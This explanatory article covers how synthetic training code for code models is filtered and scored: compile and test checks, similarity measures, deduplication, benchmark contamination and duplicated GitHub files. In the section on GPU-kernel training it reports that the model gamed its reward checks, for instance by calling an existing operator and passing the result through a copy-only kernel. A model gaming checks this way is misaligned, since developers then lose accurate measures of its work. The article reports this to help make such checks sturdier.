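# Compiler checks, similarity filters and contamination in synthetic training data for code models

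## Generated training code and the checks applied to it

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers first train it on a very large collection of source code and other text, then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically of programming tasks paired with solutions. Another model often writes this second dataset. There is too much of this synthetic training data for people to read, so developers check it automatically. They compile or run the generated programs, compare the programs with one another to remove near-copies, and compare them with benchmark tasks, the standard problems on which they will later score the model. If the comparison with benchmarks misses an overlap, no error message appears, and the model's score can rise.

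One reason to generate code instead of collecting it is that people who write good programming exercises are expensive. Chen, Arthur and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs*, add that human code contains its programmers' errors and can expose personal or company information, and that some languages, such as COBOL, have too little of it. Code generation now happens on a very large scale. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a collection of more than 850 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The *X-Coder* (2026) project fine-tuned its models and then trained them by reinforcement learning using only synthetic tasks, solutions and tests, although these were seeded with features of real data.

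### From seed to training example

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 hand-written tasks of all kinds and had the language model GPT-3 write more, showing it eight examples at a time, until they had about 52,000 instructions. To keep the collection varied, they added a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest sequence of tokens they share in the same order. One of the team then reviewed a random sample of 200 examples. In 92% the instruction described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable answer, and 54% were sound in every part. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, but most of the checks described below exist because a model can write a sensible task and still answer it incorrectly.

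Code Alpaca applied the same method to programming in 2023, using ChatGPT to expand 21 seed tasks into 20,000 instructions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Magicoder*, thought that so few seeds were too narrow a base. Their method, OSS-Instruct, gives a model one to fifteen consecutive lines from a public code file and asks it to write a programming problem and solution inspired by them. They generated 75,000 examples this way and did not remove incomplete solutions, because they believed a model could still learn from noisy examples.

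Later pipelines are stricter. The one in *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) has most of the usual parts and runs as follows.

1. **Seed.** The team took 5 million documented Python functions from a public code collection. They ran a type checker over them, then removed benchmark items, poorly documented functions and near-duplicates, which left 250,000.
2. **Task.** A model listed the programming concepts in each function, such as pattern matching, and wrote a new task around them at a randomly chosen level of difficulty.
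3. **Solution.** The same model wrote several answers to each task, each with its own tests.
4. **Check.** The team ran every answer against its tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can do little damage. They discarded the failures and picked one passing answer per task at random.
5. **Fine-tuning.** The surviving 74,000 pairs went back into training the model that had written them.

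The third step has a weak point, because a model that misreads the task may write a wrong solution and a wrong test that accepts it. *OpenCoder* (2024) had a teacher model write tests for each code sample, which helps only as far as the teacher reads the task correctly. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) checked code with a syntax parser and a model that scores correctness before running it in the sandbox, and let the generating model revise failed solutions until they passed or it ran out of attempts.

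### What each check establishes

"Checked" can therefore mean very different things. The following Python function should add up the first n numbers in a list, and it contains an off-by-one error:

```python
def sum_first(values: list[int], n: int) -> int:
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += values[i]
    return total
```

Python counts list positions from zero, so the loop should start at 0. As written, it skips the first number. Given the list [2, 4, 6] and n = 3, the function returns 10 instead of 12. The table lists the available checks from weakest to strongest, with the result of each for this function.

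| Check | What a pass establishes | Verdict on `sum_first` |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the grammar of the language | Accepts |
| Type checking | Operations suit the kinds of values they receive | Accepts |
| Compiling | The compiler can translate the program under all the rules it enforces | Accepts |
| Linking | Every function the program calls has a definition in the program or its libraries | Accepts a C version; Python has no separate linking step |
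| Running | The program finishes on some input without crashing | Accepts |
| Passing tests | The output is right on the chosen inputs | Depends on the inputs |
| Formal proof | The program meets a written specification on every permitted input | Rejects, if the specification is right |

This order is a rule of thumb based on how much each check reveals about a program's behaviour. A program can pass a more informative check and still fail a less informative one. For example, many Python programs pass their tests but would fail a type checker.

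Running the function would have exposed the opposite mistake. If the loop had read one number too many, Python would have raised an error when n equalled the length of the list. In C, the same mistake reads whatever is in memory after the list and may return a number without an error.

Whether a test catches the error depends on its inputs. The function correctly returns 0 for an empty list with n = 0. It also correctly returns 10 for [0, 4, 6] with n = 3, but only because the number it skips is zero. The function would pass if these were the only tests. Testing it on [2, 4, 6] reveals the error. A proof covers every list, but someone has to specify what the function should do, and a specification that required only a whole-number result would still allow the error.

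Real tests have such gaps. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python tasks with three tests each. One task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution from the paper's best model deleted all occurrences and still passed, because no test string contained the character more than twice. The team then wrote harder tests for a sample of 50 tasks. The model had solved 33 of them by the original tests and 29 by the harder ones, so roughly 12% of the apparent successes were false. In a rarer failure, the model used the expected answers in the prompt to write a function that checked for the one number whose expected result was "true".

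The same experiments show why a compile check alone removes so little. Over 63% of the largest model's failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer; the rest were syntax errors and crashes. The models date from 2021, but syntax errors and crashes became much rarer as the models grew, so there is little reason to think they make up most failures in newer models.

Recent pipelines still discard plenty of generated code after running it. *ExecVerify* (2026) ran generated programs on generated inputs and kept 201,537 of 239,992 instances, a loss of 16%. *PrivCode++* (2026) first applies an execution filter, then has a separate model describe each surviving program in words and compares that description with the original instruction. The comparison removed a further 5.91% of the programs, which ran but matched their instructions poorly.

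The usefulness of a compile check also depends on the language. Python's built-in `compile()` function translates a program into bytecode for the interpreter to run, but checks little beyond grammar. It doesn't detect a misspelled variable, a call with too few arguments or a missing library, which cause errors only when the program reaches the relevant line. The pipeline in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) uses `compile()` to drop files that are not valid Python 3.10, then runs a style checker and keeps only files that score at least 7 out of 10.

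A Rust compiler rejects all three of those mistakes, along with mismatched types and many unsafe uses of memory. A Go compiler rejects a program that imports a library it never uses. *CodeForge-MA* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a competition entry covering six languages, reports that generated code which looked plausible often failed to compile, particularly in Rust and Go. Two datasets whose makers both say that every program compiles may therefore have passed checks of very different strictness. Neither check would catch the off-by-one error in `sum_first`, which compiles even when translated faithfully into Rust.

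### How developers score the result

Tests also supply the score of the finished model. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of benchmark tasks that a model solves with a single attempt. Its general form, pass@k, is the share it solves when it has k attempts and one success is enough. Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

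pass@k = average over all tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong; subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one is right. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5 the fraction is 56/252, and the task contributes 0.78. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n.

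Computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed success rate p = c/n is a shortcut that gives estimates that are too low on average, because it treats the attempts as if they were drawn with replacement. In the example it gives 0.67. The choice of k affects the score far more than the choice of formula. Codex, the model in that work, solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

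Those tasks were the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, which have an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their training data came from GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problem sets. HumanEval+ keeps the same problems and adds about 80 times as many tests. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects dated problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so that testers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends.

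Generated data works well by these measures. Fine-tuning on the 75,000 OSS-Instruct examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval+ score from 34.1 to 55.5, while fine-tuning on the same number of real functions paired with their comments left it at 34.1. Fine-tuning on the 74,000 pairs from *SelfCodeAlign* raised a different model's score from 45.7 to 67.1.

It is harder to tell whether such gains reflect programming skill or familiarity with the benchmark. In *Magicoder*, Wei and colleagues measured how closely three synthetic datasets resembled HumanEval, and found theirs the least similar and Code Alpaca the most. This supports their own result, but not everyone else's. Jain and colleagues found a group of models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, that did well on HumanEval and poorly on LiveCodeBench. Copied test problems would explain this, but so would fine-tuning data full of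 short, self-contained functions in the HumanEval style, even if none were copied. Their dated problems give clearer evidence. On LeetCode tasks, one DeepSeek model's score fell steeply for problems released after August 2023, as one would expect if it had trained on the older ones.

### Repetition and overlap

Repetition and contamination in a training set are easy to confuse. Repetition means that the set contains the same exercise many times, which developers address by deduplication, comparing training examples with each other. Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their equivalents in the training set. Developers address it by decontamination, which compares training examples with the benchmark and removes the matches.

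Repetition and contamination need separate fixes. Deduplicating a dataset that holds three copies of a HumanEval problem removes two and leaves the dataset contaminated, while decontamination would leave in place a thousand copies of an exercise that appears in no benchmark. The two problems also do different harm. Repetition gives some exercises far more weight in training than others, and a developer who sets part of the dataset aside for testing may find near-copies of the test examples in the part used for training. Contamination inflates the published score, which other people rely on.

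Deduplication and decontamination are confused partly because of vocabulary. The *OpenCoder* paper, under the heading "Decontamination", uses "strict data deduplication" to describe removing examples that contain the function names of benchmark tasks or share any run of ten tokens with the test sets, which is decontamination. Using the same tools for both steps adds to the confusion. Gu and colleagues apply one similarity threshold both between training prompts and against benchmark prompts. *Seed-Coder* separates the two steps, using file fingerprints to find duplicates in the code collection and a ten-word overlap rule for benchmarks. *Magicoder* also separates them, and its decontamination removed only nine examples, probably because the seed code had already been decontaminated.

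A compiler cannot detect repetition or contamination, because both are relations between a program and other programs, and the compiler checks each program on its own against the rules of the language. Five hundred copies of a corrected `sum_first` all compile. The stronger checks do not help either. If a benchmark included that task, the benchmark's own solution would parse, compile, run, pass its tests and satisfy a proof. An execution filter might even make contamination slightly worse, because a generating model that has memorised a benchmark solution will tend to reproduce it correctly, and the filter will keep it while discarding less reliable answers to unfamiliar problems.

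## How a filter decides that two programs are too alike

To find repetition or contamination, a developer has to score how alike two programs are and set a cut-off above which they count as a match. Developers choose such different scoring methods and cut-offs that a dataset with no near-copies under one team's rule can have many under another's.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) use two of the common scores in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*. Their team at Makora trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write GPU kernels, small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Expert-written kernels are scarce and mostly proprietary, so the team gave the model tasks instead of finished kernels to imitate, and used reinforcement learning to reward kernels that worked and ran fast. Each task is working code in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning,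 and the model must reproduce its result with a kernel in the Triton language.

The tasks came from public repositories, and a language model proposed realistic sizes for their inputs. The team tested on an extended, 264-task version of KernelBench, a public benchmark of similar tasks. Code collected from the web could easily contain copies of KernelBench tasks, so the team filtered the collection in two stages.

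The first stage uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The team computed an embedding for every training task and every KernelBench task, then removed any training task whose distance from its nearest KernelBench task was less than 0.45. The second stage compared the sets of tokens in pairs of programs and removed pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8. The team calls both stages deduplication, although the first is decontamination.

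Most other teams state their embedding cut-offs as a cosine, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one treats them as arrows in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both arrows a and b have length 1, the distance d between their tips gives the cosine directly:

d² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos θ, so cos θ = 1 − d²/2

A distance of 0.45 corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 0.2025/2, or about 0.90. A lower distance means a higher cosine, so the rule removes tasks with a cosine above 0.90. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32, and a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to one of 0.63.

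### What the kernels had to pass

The compile and correctness checks applied to the kernels that GPT-5 wrote during training. A kernel that failed to compile earned a reward of zero. If it compiled, the grader ran it and the PyTorch original on the same test inputs, and again gave zero if any output differed by 0.001 or more. Only then did it measure speed, over 100 timed runs. A correct kernel earned

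reward = σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and the speedup is relative to TorchInductor, PyTorch's own compiler. A correct kernel that only equals the compiler's speed earns 0.55, one three times as fast earns 0.90, and even a hopelessly slow one earns about 0.31.

Tehrani and colleagues list six ways in which the model got past these checks and collected rewards without doing the work. In one, the program called PyTorch's existing operator and then passed the result through a Triton kernel that only copied it. Such a program compiles and returns the right numbers. The team therefore added an analysis of whether the program ever reaches a kernel of its own, and used GPT-5 as a judge to look for the remaining tricks.

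With one attempt per task, training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0% and the share that beat TorchInductor from 14.8% to 21.8%. The average speedup rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, so the typical correct kernel was still slower than the compiler's. In a larger system that searches through many candidates, correctness reached 97.4% and the average speedup was 2.12.

### Six measures applied to one small function

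How far such scores reflect new skill depends partly on how well the filter separated the training tasks from KernelBench. A small example shows what each kind of score can detect. This function finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers by calling itself:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(b, a % b)
```

The next version changes only the names:

```python
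def common(x, y):
    if y == 0:
        return x
    return common(y, x % y)
```

The last version keeps the original names but replaces the recursion with a loop:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b != 0:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

All three programs return the same answer for any two whole numbers. Software engineers call such programs code clones, and *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual four types. Type 1 clones differ only in comments and layout. Type 2 clones may also differ in names, data types and fixed values, and type 3 clones may also differ in some of their statements. Type 4 clones do the same job with dissimilar syntax. The renamed function is a type 2 clone of the original, so it is a near-duplicate. The loop is closer to a type 4 clone, or semantic duplicate.

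For the scores below, each name, keyword, number and symbol counts as one token. Line breaks and indentation do not count, so each function has 24 tokens.

The comparison that needs the least computation is an exact hash. A hash function h turns a text of any length into a short number, so that identical texts always get the same number and different texts almost never do. Two programs match if h(A) = h(B). Changing a single character breaks the match, so developers often standardise the text first. Tehrani and colleagues parsed each kernel, removed its comments and printed it in a uniform layout before looking it up in a cache of earlier test results. Over three weeks, about 16% of lookups found a match, which saved 227.6 hours of repeated testing. Standardising the layout alone would not make either of the other gcd functions match the original. Replacing every name with a number, in order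 of first appearance, would make the renamed function identical to it.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The bluntest rule flags a training example if it shares even one n-gram with a benchmark item. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) applies this rule to generated text with n = 10, and in the worst case flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents. A more graded version calculates

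overlap = (tokens of the item that lie in a shared n-gram) / (all tokens of the item)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, uses this version with n = 8 and sets a separate cut-off for each benchmark. The original gcd function and the renamed one share no run longer than four tokens, while the original and the loop share a run of eight, which is the whole first line. A 10-gram rule therefore misses both copies. An 8-gram rule catches the loop, but it would also flag any other function that began with `def gcd(a, b):`, regardless of the rest of its code.

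Jaccard similarity compares two sets, here the sets of distinct tokens:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The original and the renamed function each have 13 distinct tokens and share 10 of the 16 that appear in either, which gives a similarity of 0.63. The original and the loop share 11 of 16, or 0.69. The score can also be too high, because sets ignore order and repetition. Changing the last line of the original to `return gcd(b, b % a)` leaves the set of tokens unchanged, so the similarity is 1, but given 18 and 12, the new function returns 12 instead of their greatest common divisor, 6.

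ROUGE-L takes order into account. For two texts of m and n tokens whose longest shared sequence, gaps allowed, has L tokens,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

L is 15 for the renamed function and 17 for the loop, giving scores of 0.63 and 0.71.

A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts: a loop, for instance, contains a condition and a body, and the condition contains a comparison. There are many ways to score two trees. A simple one ignores names and counts the parts that have parts of their own. If the two trees have p and q of these and share S, then

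tree similarity = 2S / (p + q)

The renamed function is identical to the original by this score. The loop version has nine such parts and the original has eight. They share three: the parameter list, the expression `a % b` and the statement `return a`. Their score is therefore 6/17, or 0.35.

The last measure, the cosine between embeddings, is

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

and its value depends on the model that produced the embeddings.

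| Measure | Renamed copy | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | No match | No match |
| Exact hash after numbering the names | Match | No match |
| Longest shared run of tokens | 4 | 8 |
| Jaccard, single tokens | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Jaccard, runs of five tokens | 0 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Tree similarity, names ignored | 1 | 0.35 |
| Embedding cosine | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

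Every similarity score based on raw tokens is higher for the loop than for the renamed copy, even though anyone could produce the renamed copy with search and replace. This is because token scores measure shared vocabulary, which the loop kept. Changing the names in the loop as well would lower its scores to 0.42 on Jaccard and 0.38 on ROUGE-L.

Tehrani and colleagues write that a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 indicates nearly identical structure even where variable names differ. This claim is doubtful for short programs, since three new names lowered the score to 0.63 in this example. It is more plausible for long PyTorch programs, where much of the vocabulary is library names and keywords that stay the same after renaming. A tree comparison that ignores names avoids the problem.

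Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, also trained a model to write kernels and tested it on KernelBench, but they generated their tasks by having a model combine up to five PyTorch operators. They excluded tasks that closely resembled KernelBench test cases. They also point out that an earlier system, CUDA-L1, was trained and tested on KernelBench without a proper split, which is contamination that can be detected without a similarity score.

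### Whether embeddings detect the loop

Only the embedding has a realistic chance of matching the loop without also matching many unrelated functions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the check that Microsoft's phi-1 team ran on their generated exercises in 2023. The team found that n-gram overlap failed on code because it could not detect similar logic in two functions. The distance between normalised embeddings, which Makora also uses, worked well.

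More recent evidence is less encouraging. Xu and colleagues tested 14 clone detectors by rewriting one program in each pair without changing its behaviour. They used 51 kinds of rewrite, including renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition and turning one kind of loop into another. To check that behaviour stayed the same, they ran hundreds of the rewritten programs alongside the originals and found no differences in output. In 25 combinations of detector and dataset, a detector based on tokens, trees or graphs initially had an F1 score above 90%. (F1 combines the share of true clones a detector finds with the share of its reported clones that are real.) After all the rewrites were applied together, the score fell by at least 10 percentage points in 21 of the 25. CodeBERT, a model trained on code and natural language, fell from 94% to 20% on one dataset.

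These detectors were trained to give a yes or no answer, so the results do not apply directly to distances between embeddings. But CodeBERT learns its representations of code in much the same way as embedding models do, and the rewrites were milder than the gcd example because Xu and colleagues left out changes of algorithm. Developers should therefore test embeddings on rewritten programs before relying on them to find such programs.

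### Finding similar pairs without comparing them all

Makora's final pool held 11,363 tasks. Comparing each with 264 benchmark tasks takes about three million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Comparing a large training set with itself takes much more work, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, gives the example of a million documents, which form half a trillion pairs. Even at a millionth of a second per pair, a laptop would need almost six days to compare them all.

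The usual solution combines MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing. MinHash replaces each program's set of tokens, or of short runs of tokens, with a compact signature. It applies a hash function to every element of the set and keeps the smallest result, then repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions to get a signature of 100 numbers.

The probability that two sets have the same smallest hash value equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number that occur in either set. A random hash function is equally likely to give the smallest value to any element that occurs in either set, and the sets' smallest values match only if that element belongs to both. The share of positions at which two signatures agree therefore estimates the sets' Jaccard similarity.

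Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing most of the signatures. One cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and sorts the programs into buckets, band by band, so that two programs share a bucket if all r numbers in that band agree. Any two programs that share at least one bucket become a candidate pair, and only candidates get a closer look. For two programs with Jaccard similarity s:

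1. The chance that they agree on all r numbers of a given band is s^r.
2. The chance that they disagree somewhere in that band is 1 − s^r.
3. The chance that they disagree somewhere in every band is (1 − s^r)^b.
4. The chance that they become candidates is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

As s rises, this probability stays close to zero at first, then climbs steeply and levels off near one. The steep part lies around s = (1/b)^(1/r), so a developer can move it by changing b and r. In the textbook's example of 20 bands of 5 rows, the formula gives about 0.55.

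The table compares those values with ones calculated for the settings in *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), from Infosys AI Research. The Infosys team used 10 bands of 11 to remove near-duplicates from mathematical training data, and counted two texts as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity was above 0.75.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming candidates, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of becoming candidates, 10 bands of 11 |
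|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.996 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | above 0.9999 | 0.98 |

With 20 bands of 5, only about one in 3,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.8 fails to become a candidate. With the Infosys settings, about two-thirds of pairs at the stated cut-off of 0.75 and four in ten pairs at 0.8 never become candidates. The filter still removed a further 20% of the tokens, but its effective cut-off was higher than stated. The textbook advises anyone who wants to avoid missing duplicates to choose b and r so that the steep part of the curve lies below the intended cut-off, which requires more comparisons.

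### The order of the stages

The measures need very different amounts of computation. An exact hash takes one quick calculation per program, and MinHash takes a few hundred. An embedding takes one run of a neural network per program. An LLM judge, a language model asked whether two examples match, has to run once for every pair. Developers with a lot of data therefore usually start with the measures that need the least computation and use the more demanding ones on what remains.

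A filter can connect its stages in two ways. In the first, each stage removes examples by itself, and an example stays in the dataset only if it passes every stage. Makora's filter works this way, so a copy that the embedding stage missed can still fail the Jaccard stage. The order of the stages hardly affects which examples survive. The team ran the stage that needs more compute first, which does no harm with so few tasks.

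In the second arrangement, an early stage only proposes pairs, and a later stage confirms or rejects them. Examples are locality-sensitive hashing followed by an exact Jaccard calculation, and an embedding search followed by an LLM judge. The later stage cannot recover a pair that the early stage misses. With 20 bands of 5, at most 47% of the pairs at a similarity of 0.5 can be confirmed, however good the second stage is. If two stages each recognise 60% of the true matches and their errors are independent, they catch 84% together when either can remove an example, but only 36% when the second just confirms what the first proposes.

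Teams use the second arrangement to reduce false alarms. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes using both arrangements for a computer security model. The team ran exact matching, n-gram overlap and embedding similarity side by side, then had a language model check some of the embedding matches. They needed this check because texts about computer security all resemble one another, so embedding similarity produced too many matches. They also raised the cosine cut-off to between 0.75 and 0.8. The language model could remove false matches but could not add any that embedding similarity had missed.

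### How much the cut-off decides

KernelBench is also narrow, since every task is a short PyTorch program. This is a reason to use a high cut-off like Makora's 0.90. Tehrani and colleagues say they chose theirs by experiment, to remove true duplicates while keeping problems that were similar but distinct. However, a high cut-off lets more reworded copies through.

*ExecVerify* uses an even higher threshold. Its team embedded the description of each generated problem, found the most similar benchmark question and flagged any problem with a cosine similarity above 0.95. No problem exceeded that figure, so they removed nothing and considered the dataset effectively free of contamination. They call the threshold conservative, but while it avoids deleting data unnecessarily, it can miss contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that a substantial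 part of the training examples with a cosine above just 0.8 to a benchmark task were semantic duplicates.

Cosines from different embedding models are not strictly comparable, and ExecVerify's dataset may well be clean. Its programs exercise Python's built-in types and methods. The team also inspected some of the most similar pairs by hand and found them substantially different, which is better evidence than the absence of pairs with a cosine above 0.95.

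Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SCoder*, set a much stricter Jaccard cut-off of 0.5. They trained small models to write programming exercises from snippets of existing code. The snippets were documented Python functions from the Stack, a large public code collection, and they removed near-duplicates using MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing with that cut-off. Next they discarded functions with syntax errors or no return statement, used a model to remove poor code, and removed overlaps with benchmarks by n-gram matching.

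On the single-token scores above, a cut-off of 0.5 would remove both copies of the gcd function, while Makora's 0.8 would keep both. A cut-off is hard to interpret without knowing what the sets contain. If the elements are runs of five tokens instead of single tokens, the loop's similarity to the original drops from 0.69 to 0.14, and either cut-off would keep it.

SCoder also applied its filter before the generation step. A strict rule does little harm at that point, since public code is plentiful and a wrongly discarded function is easy to replace. The filter made the seed functions different from one another, but a model can still write the same exercise from two different seeds, so the 60,000 generated exercises may be less varied than the seeds. Makora's pipeline has a milder version of this problem, because the team describes changing the input sizes after the comparison with KernelBench.

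Lowering the cut-off can catch missed copies, but it can also flag unrelated programs. Xu and colleagues found that, after the rewrites, some detectors gave true clones lower scores but still ranked them above unrelated programs, so a lower cut-off would recover many of the lost matches. Other detectors no longer separated the two groups well, so a lower cut-off would bring in unrelated programs along with the clones. N-gram rules have the same problem. The Llama 3 team found 8-gram overlap so common on some benchmarks that they could not estimate its effect on scores well. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) searched for shared runs as short as 6 tokens, where earlier work had used 13, and accepted more false alarms to reduce misses.

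Even if a filter removed every copy of the test tasks, a model could still score higher because it had trained on other tasks from the same benchmark. Tehrani and colleagues trained one version of GPT-5 on 100 tasks chosen at random from their own training set and another on 100 tasks from KernelBench, then tested both on 166 other KernelBench tasks. Without this extra training, GPT-5 solved 36.1% of the test tasks. The version trained on 100 outside tasks solved 41.0%, and the version trained on 100 KernelBench tasks solved 56.6%, close to the 58.4% solved by a version trained on 1,000 outside tasks.

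The test tasks were not in the training data, so the advantage of nearly 16 points came from training on tasks of the same kind. Some of the advantage may come from near-duplicates within KernelBench, since the team describes no similarity filter between the 100 tasks and the 166. The team uses the result to argue for choosing training data that resembles the intended use. The result also means that a developer who generates tasks in the style of a benchmark can gain many points on it without copying any of its items, and no cut-off for near-duplicates would prevent that.

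## Duplicate files in code collections

Researchers first used human-written code to measure how near-copies distort test scores, several years before developers trained models on much generated code. They trained a model on some files from GitHub and tested it on the rest. This test is fair only if the test files are new to the model, but many of them were copies or near-copies of training files.

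### The scale of copying on GitHub

*DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) analysed 428 million files from 4.5 million projects and found only 85 million distinct ones. The analysis excluded forks, which are copies of whole projects that GitHub labels as such.

The team looked for copies at three levels. An exact hash found identical files, a second hash found files that differed only in comments, spacing or token order, and a clone detector called SourcererCC found files that shared at least 80% of their tokens. *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023), a thesis by a member of the team, gives the share of files that remained distinct at each level.

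| | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, in millions | 72.9 | 61.6 | 31.6 | 261.7 |
| Distinct by exact hash | 60% | 27% | 29% | 6% |
| Distinct by token hash | 56% | 23% | 27% | 5% |
| Distinct at 80% similarity | 30% | 13% | 19% | 3% |

Many programmers stored the libraries their project used alongside their own code, which explains the JavaScript figure. Only 6% of JavaScript projects did this through the standard folder for libraries, but those folders held almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. Of the files outside those folders, 89% were still copies. *DéjàVu* traces much of the copying in the other languages to popular libraries too. Most of the near-copies that the team examined by hand came from tools that automatically write a project's standard files, so generated code was already repetitive well before language models wrote it.

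Choosing popular projects does not eliminate duplicate files. Among the thousand most popular projects in each language, Máj reports duplication of 44% for JavaScript, 41% for C++, 28% for Python and 9% for Java.

### From copied files to inflated scores

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured how this copying affected models' scores. He searched for near-copies in ten public datasets whose makers had already removed exact copies.

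Allamanis compares files only by their identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and literals (fixed values such as numbers and strings). Two files are duplicates if the Jaccard similarity of these items is above 0.8 when each distinct item counts once, and above 0.7 when repeated occurrences count. He ignored files with fewer than 20 identifiers. Without that limit, the rule would match the original gcd function with the loop version (scores of 1 and 0.75) but not with the renamed copy (0.14 on the first measure). He checked 200 reported pairs by hand, and all were real duplicates. This suggests that the rule raises few false alarms, but the check didn't measure how many copies it misses.

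Deleting all but one file from each group of duplicates would remove 4.7% of the cleanest dataset, Java-Small, and about a fifth of two widely used ones, Java-Large and JavaScript-150k. It would remove 68.7% of Concode, a collection of single Java methods. Short pieces of code probably repeat more often than whole files.

Splitting such a dataset at random puts many copies on both sides. If each file has a probability k of going into the training set, a group of v duplicates ends up on both sides with probability

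1 − k^v − (1 − k)^v

If a random split puts 60% of files in the training set, the chance that a group of duplicates ends up with files both inside and outside that set is 48% for a pair and 91% for a group of five. In Java-Large, a random split would make 24.1% of the test files near-copies of training files. The dataset's original split, which keeps all files from a project together, reduced that share to 8.9%.

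Allamanis then trained several models on data with duplicates and tested each one twice, once with copies of training files in the test set and once with those copies removed. He also trained versions on deduplicated data. The table shows accuracy in percent for every model except code2vec, for which it shows the F1 score.

| Model and task | Copies in the test set | No copies in the test set | No copies in training or test |
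|---|---|---|---|
| Simple language model, next token | 55.1 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Simple language model, identifiers only | 17.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| code2vec, naming methods | 51.0 | 44.7 | 46.0 |
| PHOG, completing identifiers | 61.4 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
| JsNice, naming variables | 55.0 | 34.4 | 29.4 |

The copies inflated every score, and they more than doubled the simple model's accuracy on identifiers. The effect was largest for identifiers because many are rare, and a model can hardly guess a rare name unless it has seen the file. Removing copies from the training data as well made much less difference, except for JsNice, so deduplication in these experiments mainly corrected the scores and did little to improve the models.

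These models are tiny by current standards, and Allamanis writes that the results would not surprise a statistician. He also points out that duplicates do not always make a test unfair. Programmers paste duplicate code instead of typing it, so a completion tool should be tested on new code. But people who used JsNice to recover the variable names in scrambled code often submitted common libraries, so recognising known files was part of the tool's purpose.

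### How a share of copies changes an average

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. If a share s of the test items are near-copies of training items, then

reported accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy on new items + s × accuracy on copied items

and the inflation is s × (accuracy on copied items − accuracy on new items).

Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, of which 240 are near-copies of training tasks. Model A solves 40% of the new tasks. It solves 90% of the copied ones because it has memorised much of its training data. Model B is better at new tasks but has memorised less.

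| | New tasks | Copied tasks | Reported accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 90% | 52.0% | 12.0 points |
| Model B | 44% | 60% | 47.8% | 3.8 points |

Model A appears better by more than four points, although model B is better on new tasks. If the share of copies falls to 8.9%, as in Java-Large when split by project, A scores 44.5% and B 45.4%, so the ranking is correct again. Copies could realistically reverse a ranking in this way, because Allamanis found that the gap between his two tests widened as he enlarged the simple language model. A larger model can memorise more, so a comparison on a contaminated test set tends to favour it.

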